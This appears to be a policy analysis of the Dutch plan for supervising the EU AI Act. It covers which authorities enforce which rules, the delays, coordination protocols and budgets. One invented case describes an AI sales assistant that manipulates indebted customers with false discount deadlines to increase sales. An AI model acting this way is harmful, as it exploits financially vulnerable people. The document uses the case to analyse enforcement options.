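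The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AFM, working from the provisional agreement, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for credit scoring and insurance pricing. The delay gives the Netherlands another sixteen months to appoint supervisors for that part of the Act. It did not affect the original bans, which already applied. The duties to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake also kept their date of 2 August 2026.

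The amendments also removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. *Akkoord Omnibus AI* (2026), a briefing note for the state secretary from the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, reports that the cabinet had opposed moving product laws in this way but that other member states and the European Parliament had insisted on doing so for machinery. In return, the negotiators agreed that the AI requirements would become part of the machinery rules. The NVWA and the NLA therefore lose one category from the cabinet's table, but both keep other products, so there are still ten authorities.

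The two bans the EU added in July require little change to the Dutch plan. The bill designates authorities for the Act's whole chapter on prohibited practices, so the AP would enforce the new bans too, except where the AI Office has jurisdiction.

This exception changes the AP's task more than any other amendment, because the cabinet wrote its letter before the AI Office gained its exclusive competence. Booking.com, for example, is a very large online platform with its headquarters in Amsterdam. If an AI assistant on its site manipulated travellers, the AI Office would handle the case under the AI Act, while the AP would handle a similar case at a small Dutch travel site.

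This change does not reduce the ACM's powers, because it had none under the AI Act and keeps those it has under consumer law. For an assistant on a very large platform, the AI Office would therefore replace the AP as the authority the ACM most needs to coordinate with. The Dutch bill can do little to shape the relationship between the ACM and the AI Office.

### The timetable and enforcement in the meantime

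The consultation ended in early June 2026. Alongside it, the government asked all intended market surveillance authorities to assess whether they could carry out and enforce the bill. It also sought other opinions, including one from the AP on data protection and one from the council for the judiciary. The ACM is not an intended authority, so its assessment was not required, but it could respond to the consultation.

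A revised bill then had to go to the council of ministers, a step that Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering planned for "around the summer", and then to the Council of State for advice. After processing this advice, the cabinet could submit the bill to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, but only once it had found the money for the new tasks. Both houses then had to approve it. Even without setbacks, the act had little chance of entering into force before 2027. The consultation draft leaves the date of entry into force blank.

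Until the Dutch implementing act is in force, the new authorities cannot use the AI Act's enforcement powers in the Netherlands. The AFM writes that it can supervise the bans and the transparency obligations only after its formal designation. The same applies to the AP. Its powers under the bill would include imposing fines, ordering the removal of online content with a judge's permission, and making test purchases under a false identity. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), members of parliament asked what supervisors could do in the meantime.

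The bans still bind companies in the meantime, so people harmed by a prohibited practice could try to rely on the ban in a civil court. The AI Office's powers come from EU law and do not depend on the Dutch act. Dutch supervisors can also keep enforcing the laws they already oversee, so the ACM's position is stronger for now than the formal plan suggests. Consumer law already allows the ACM to investigate and fine a shop that uses AI to mislead consumers, while the AP can act only if the shop has also broken data protection law.

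Existing laws do not cover everything, however. A web shop that does not tell customers its sales assistant is a chatbot breaches the transparency obligations, but no Dutch authority can yet fine it for that. The ACM could step in only if the omission also made the sales practice unfair, for example because customers bought something they otherwise would not have. If an employer uses a banned system to read its employees' emotions, consumer law does not apply. The AP might be able to act under data protection law, but it would have to prove a breach of that law instead of applying the ban.

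## Where the positions part: spread or concentrated supervision, and who should act on manipulation

Members of parliament had doubts about dividing supervision among ten authorities. In written questions that the Tweede Kamer published in 2026, the liberal parties D66 and VVD, the left-wing PRO, the Christian democratic CDA and the right-wing JA21 asked how ten authorities could enforce one law consistently and who would pay for it. None of them asked why the cabinet had left out the ACM, although the ACM's role also depends on whether supervision is spread or concentrated.

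### The case for each model

AI is often one part of a product that a supervisor already knows. The labour inspectorate knows how lifts fail, and that knowledge still applies when software controls the doors. An inspector without it could check all the software's documentation and still miss the danger. If supervision is spread, the lift manufacturer also keeps dealing with one authority, which judges the machine and its AI together. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat relies on both arguments. It wants organisations to recognise their supervisor and wants to avoid several supervisors checking the same product. Spreading supervision has another advantage, which the cabinet does not mention. An authority that is short of staff has to set priorities, and if it is the only one, nobody supervises the AI in the areas it drops.

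The first argument for concentrating supervision is that the AI Act uses the same concepts for banks, schools and toy makers, and a software company that sells to all of them needs one interpretation. AI specialists are also scarce, as JA21 pointed out. The AFM has budgeted four full-time posts for its work under the Act, to cover nearly 7,000 firms. Ten teams of four would each struggle to combine legal, statistical and technical knowledge, which one team of forty could do easily. A single authority also leaves fewer gaps. JA21 gave the example of an AI system that affects privacy, working conditions and health care at once, and PRO feared that supervisors would hesitate to act where their fields meet.

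The Dutch plan mixes the two models. Nine authorities would supervise AI in fields they already know, and the AP would cover most of the rest. The VVD objected that the cabinet had described this choice without giving a reason for spreading supervision. The objection is partly fair, because the cabinet wants familiar supervisors in one half of its plan and less fragmentation in the other, and applying either aim throughout would have led to a different plan.

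However, much of the spread of supervision across authorities comes from the Act. Five of the ten authorities supervise products under its default rule, the AFM and DNB are included under its default for finance, and the two judicial authorities are included because it protects the courts' independence. The cabinet could have departed from the defaults but saw no reason to. Where the Act left the choice open, the cabinet mostly chose concentration. The ACM's field is one of these open areas, so the case for leaving the ACM out has to rest on the benefits of concentrating supervision at the AP.

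D66 asked how the plan compares with the choices of other member states. A single authority for everything would need an unusually wide remit. It would have to be the data protection authority or an equally independent body, because the Act requires this for law enforcement and migration, and the courts would still need special treatment. In the Netherlands, the obvious candidate would be the AP, which would then also have to inspect lifts and medical devices.

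### Ten authorities and one law

D66 asked which instruments the AP and the RDI would have for keeping interpretations consistent, and suggested joint enforcement frameworks, guidelines and supervision agendas. JA21 asked how the two could enforce coordination and who would take the lead when powers overlap. The cabinet does not appear to have published its answers, so its April letter is still the best guide to its position. In that letter, the ministry says it expects coordination by the AP and the RDI to promote a uniform reading of the Act and make joint investigations possible, but it does not say who decides if two authorities disagree.

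The most concrete evidence on this problem comes from the AFM, which had to examine where its supervision borders on DNB's for its implementation test of June 2026. The AFM licenses some lenders and DNB others, so the two authorities would apply the same rule on credit scoring to competing firms. At a bank, the AFM would check whether a chatbot makes clear that it is AI, but the cause of a breach might lie in a system that DNB supervises. The two therefore have to agree on whether an application falls under the Act, whether it is high-risk and what counts as a breach. The AFM wants an extra cooperation protocol with DNB and expects to need others with the AP, the RDI and the human rights institute, but does not mention one with the ACM.

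The AFM also objects to how the bill divides the work between itself and DNB. In Dutch financial supervision, the AFM looks at how firms behave and DNB at whether they are financially sound. The AFM would like both authorities to supervise the bans and the high-risk rules, each in its own role. This would create more overlap, but each authority could use its own expertise.

These are problems between two authorities that already share a sector. Still, the AFM considers the bill workable if the government meets certain conditions, including clearer rules on confidentiality and enough staff. Its test suggests that ten authorities can apply the Act fairly uniformly, but only with a lot of consultation. EU guidance on how the Act and financial law fit together would help, but the AFM was still waiting for it in June 2026.

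Adding the ACM to the ten supervisors would create another division of responsibilities to manage, but there would be an overlap even without adding it, because the ACM will apply consumer law to some of the same conduct. For example, the AP might decide that a shop's sales technique does too little harm to fall under the AI Act's ban on manipulation, while the ACM fines the shop for using it. Both decisions could be correct because the legal tests differ, but the shop might find them hard to reconcile.

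The protocol between the ACM and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) helps somewhat, because it requires them to consult each other when the meaning of a term is unclear. If they agree on a reading and one of them uses it in public, that authority must make clear that both will follow it from then on. This rule covers terms from the laws they supervise, so it would presumably extend to the AI Act once the AP enforces it.

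### Why the AFM and not the ACM

In 2024 the supervisors listed both the ACM and the AFM as involved in the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities. But only the AFM is to enforce them, because it already works against the manipulation of consumers. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat mentions rules on careful service, sound business conduct and the design of financial products, and regards supervision of the AI bans as an addition to them. The ACM could make much the same argument for web shops, travel agencies and energy suppliers.

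The cabinet's reasons for choosing the AP do not explain the difference well either. One is that manipulation can occur in any field. This is a good reason to have one authority cover whatever the others do not, but it allows exceptions, such as the AFM's role. Another is that manipulation often involves personal data, but this is just as true of banks and insurers, for which the cabinet chose the AFM. The cabinet also wants to avoid fragmentation, which does count against the ACM, because every exception adds a boundary between authorities.

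There are better arguments for treating the AFM and the ACM differently, although the cabinet does not make them. The AFM mostly supervises licensed firms, so it is usually clear which companies it is responsible for. Most web shops need no such licence, and the ACM's share of the ban would probably depend on whether the victim was acting as a consumer. If an app used AI to pressure self-employed couriers into renting a more expensive scooter, which they use for work and in their free time, the ACM and the AP would have to decide whether the couriers were consumers before either could use the ban.

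The AFM needs AI specialists anyway, because it will supervise credit scoring. The ACM would have to prepare for a new kind of enforcement for only two or three bans, although its work on online platforms presumably requires some of the same knowledge.

The AFM's test contains arguments for both sides. The AFM's difficulties with DNB show what problems could arise from dividing supervision between the ACM and the AP. But the AFM also argues that the Act's aims fully match its own mandate as a conduct supervisor, which centres on the interests of the individual. This would also be a good argument for the ACM, at least where the individual is a consumer.

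The test also shows that the AFM expects to need new expertise for high-risk systems. It can hardly build on its existing product supervision there, because it will have to assess matters such as bias testing and technical documentation. The bans on manipulation and exploitation are closer to ordinary consumer cases, in which the ACM already investigates how a seller influenced a customer's decision.

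The cabinet can therefore defend leaving the ACM out because including it would create another boundary between supervisors' responsibilities to manage, but its reason for including the AFM would also support a role for the ACM. The ACM does not appear to have published a response to the consultation or publicly said whether it wants powers under the AI Act.

### A sales assistant and customers in debt

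An invented case shows how much depends on who the seller is. A Dutch web shop sells televisions and laptops through an AI assistant that it rents from a small Dutch software company. The shop gives the assistant its customers' payment records and instructs it to sell as much as possible. The assistant detects that customers who have missed payments respond strongly to two messages: that a discount ends tonight, and that they can pay in instalments. It starts sending these messages to them more often than to other customers. The discount does not actually end that night. One customer, who already owes money to three other shops, buys a television for €1,400 and falls further behind.

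The AP is already paying attention to AI and people in debt. In October 2026 it saw possible risks in the growing use of algorithms and AI by debt collection agencies, according to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026). In the invented case the AI gets involved earlier, while the debt is still growing. The authorities would have these options:

| Authority | Before the implementing act is in force | Afterwards |
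|---|---|---|
| ACM | Act against the shop under consumer law | The same |
| AP | Act against the shop under data protection law | Also enforce the AI Act's bans against the shop and the software company |
| AFM, if the seller is a licensed lender | Act against the lender under financial law | Also enforce the AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation against the lender |

The ACM has the easiest case. Consumer law lists some sales practices that are always unfair, and one of them is falsely claiming that an offer is about to end in order to rush customers into a decision. The ACM therefore only has to show that the shop did this, not that the claim was likely to influence the average consumer or that a customer was in debt or suffered harm. But a fine for the false deadline would not address the worst part of the case, which is that the shop puts the most pressure on people who can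 least afford to buy. The ACM could try to treat this as an aggressive practice, but it is much less certain that well-timed messages amount to undue influence.

The AP would look at the targeting. At present it can ask whether the shop was allowed to use payment records for this and whether customers knew. Under the AI Act it could apply the ban on exploiting people's social or economic situation. It would have to show that the assistant materially distorted the customers' behaviour and that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A debt of €1,400 might count as significant harm for someone who already has serious arrears, but the shop would surely dispute that. If the AP succeeded, it could also act against the software company for selling such a system. The ACM would find it difficult to act against that company, because consumer law applies to traders dealing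 with consumers.

The ACM and the AP could divide the case, as their protocol encourages, with the ACM quickly stopping the false discounts while the AP investigates the targeting.

If the seller also provides the instalment credit and has a licence from the AFM, the same conversation with the assistant would be supervised differently. The AFM could tackle both misleading information about the credit, under financial law, and the exploitation of indebted customers, under the AI Act's ban. The AP would still be responsible for the use of personal data.

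The AFM points out that the bill contains no rules on publishing warnings and penalties, so it could not warn the public about a lender that broke the Act. It also wants the law to ensure that it can use confidential information from an AI Act investigation when it enforces financial law, because having both powers would otherwise be less useful.

If a separate lender offers the credit through the shop's assistant, the AFM would deal with the lender, while the ACM and the AP would deal with the shop. Such cases may become more common. The AFM expected to start supervising providers of short-term credit in November 2026, under a new EU consumer credit directive. If the assistant also assesses who can get credit, the high-risk rules will apply to that function from December 2027.

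### Cooperation without a formal role or new money

Both the supervisors and the cabinet count on cooperation to bring in the knowledge of authorities without formal powers. The ACM and the AP already cooperate under a protocol of January 2025, which replaced one from 2020. Besides regular meetings, it allows staff of one authority to join the other's investigations and act as experts in its cases. Either authority can also advise the other on how the law applies, and this advice becomes part of the other's case file. In the web shop case, an ACM expert could therefore help the AP judge the sales technique without having any powers under the AI Act.

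The protocol also contains arrangements that could serve as models for an agreement on AI. The ACM and the AP both have powers over the security of personal data at telecom companies, but they leave enforcement to the AP. When a company breaks the rules on cookies, they decide case by case which of them acts. For spam, the ACM deals with the messages and the AP with other uses of people's contact details. This split would suit the web shop case well, because the ACM could handle what the assistant tells customers and the AP could handle how it selects them.

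But such an agreement would be voluntary. According to the protocol between the ACM and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the law obliges them to make arrangements on telecoms and data governance. The AI bill contains no similar duty. Each authority can also decide not to act in a case, as long as it informs the other. They lend each other staff only as far as possible and do not charge each other for most joint work. If an ACM investigator spent three months on an AI Act case for the AP, the ACM would bear the cost.

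The AP will find it hard to do without such help. Monterie (2026) reports in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*, based on the government's budget plans, that the AP's budget for 2027 is €56.8 million, €3.1 million less than in 2026. This cut of about 5 per cent comes just before the AP is due to take on the largest share of the work under the AI Act. The AP could still receive extra money for this work, since the cabinet left open in April whether authorities would get more funds or have to set new priorities within their existing budgets. PRO thought it unrealistic to expect no extra costs from the new tasks, and asked the cabinet to promise that the AP could continue to carry out all its tasks properly. The AP would also have little room to reassign staff, because the bill requires separate staff for the AI Act and data protection.

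The AFM is in a better position, since it can pass its costs on to the financial sector. After exploratory investigations of AI at financial firms, it concluded that its four posts would not be enough. It expects to fit the extra staff into its multi-year budget, which runs until 2028. It cannot yet estimate its IT costs, such as the cost of a system for firms to report serious incidents, and plans to review its needs in the third quarter of 2027.

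The supervisors had wanted to avoid this uncertainty. In RDI's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024), the inspectorate's edition of the third letter, they wrote that they had to prepare while the government was still drafting the law, and that the necessary money should be available for this. Two years later, on 17 November 2026, El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026) and their fellow member of parliament Zwinkels submitted a motion, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s*, noting that the government had not yet reserved any money for AI Act supervision from 2028. They asked the government to work out what supervision requires and to inform parliament before the spring budget memorandum of 2027.

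It is unclear whether the Tweede Kamer adopted the motion. If it did, the government would have to produce an estimate, but it would not have to provide the money. The cabinet can submit the implementing bill only once it has found the funding. If it waits for the spring budget, parliament will probably not start debating the bill until well into 2027.

The motion cites Article 70 of the AI Act, which requires member states to give their authorities sufficient resources. This duty applies to designated authorities, so it gives the ten a legal argument for more money but does not help the ACM. The ACM would have to pay for its contribution from the budget for its other work, so helping the AP with an AI Act case would compete with investigations in which the ACM can impose a fine itself. When money is tight, the ACM will probably put its own cases first.
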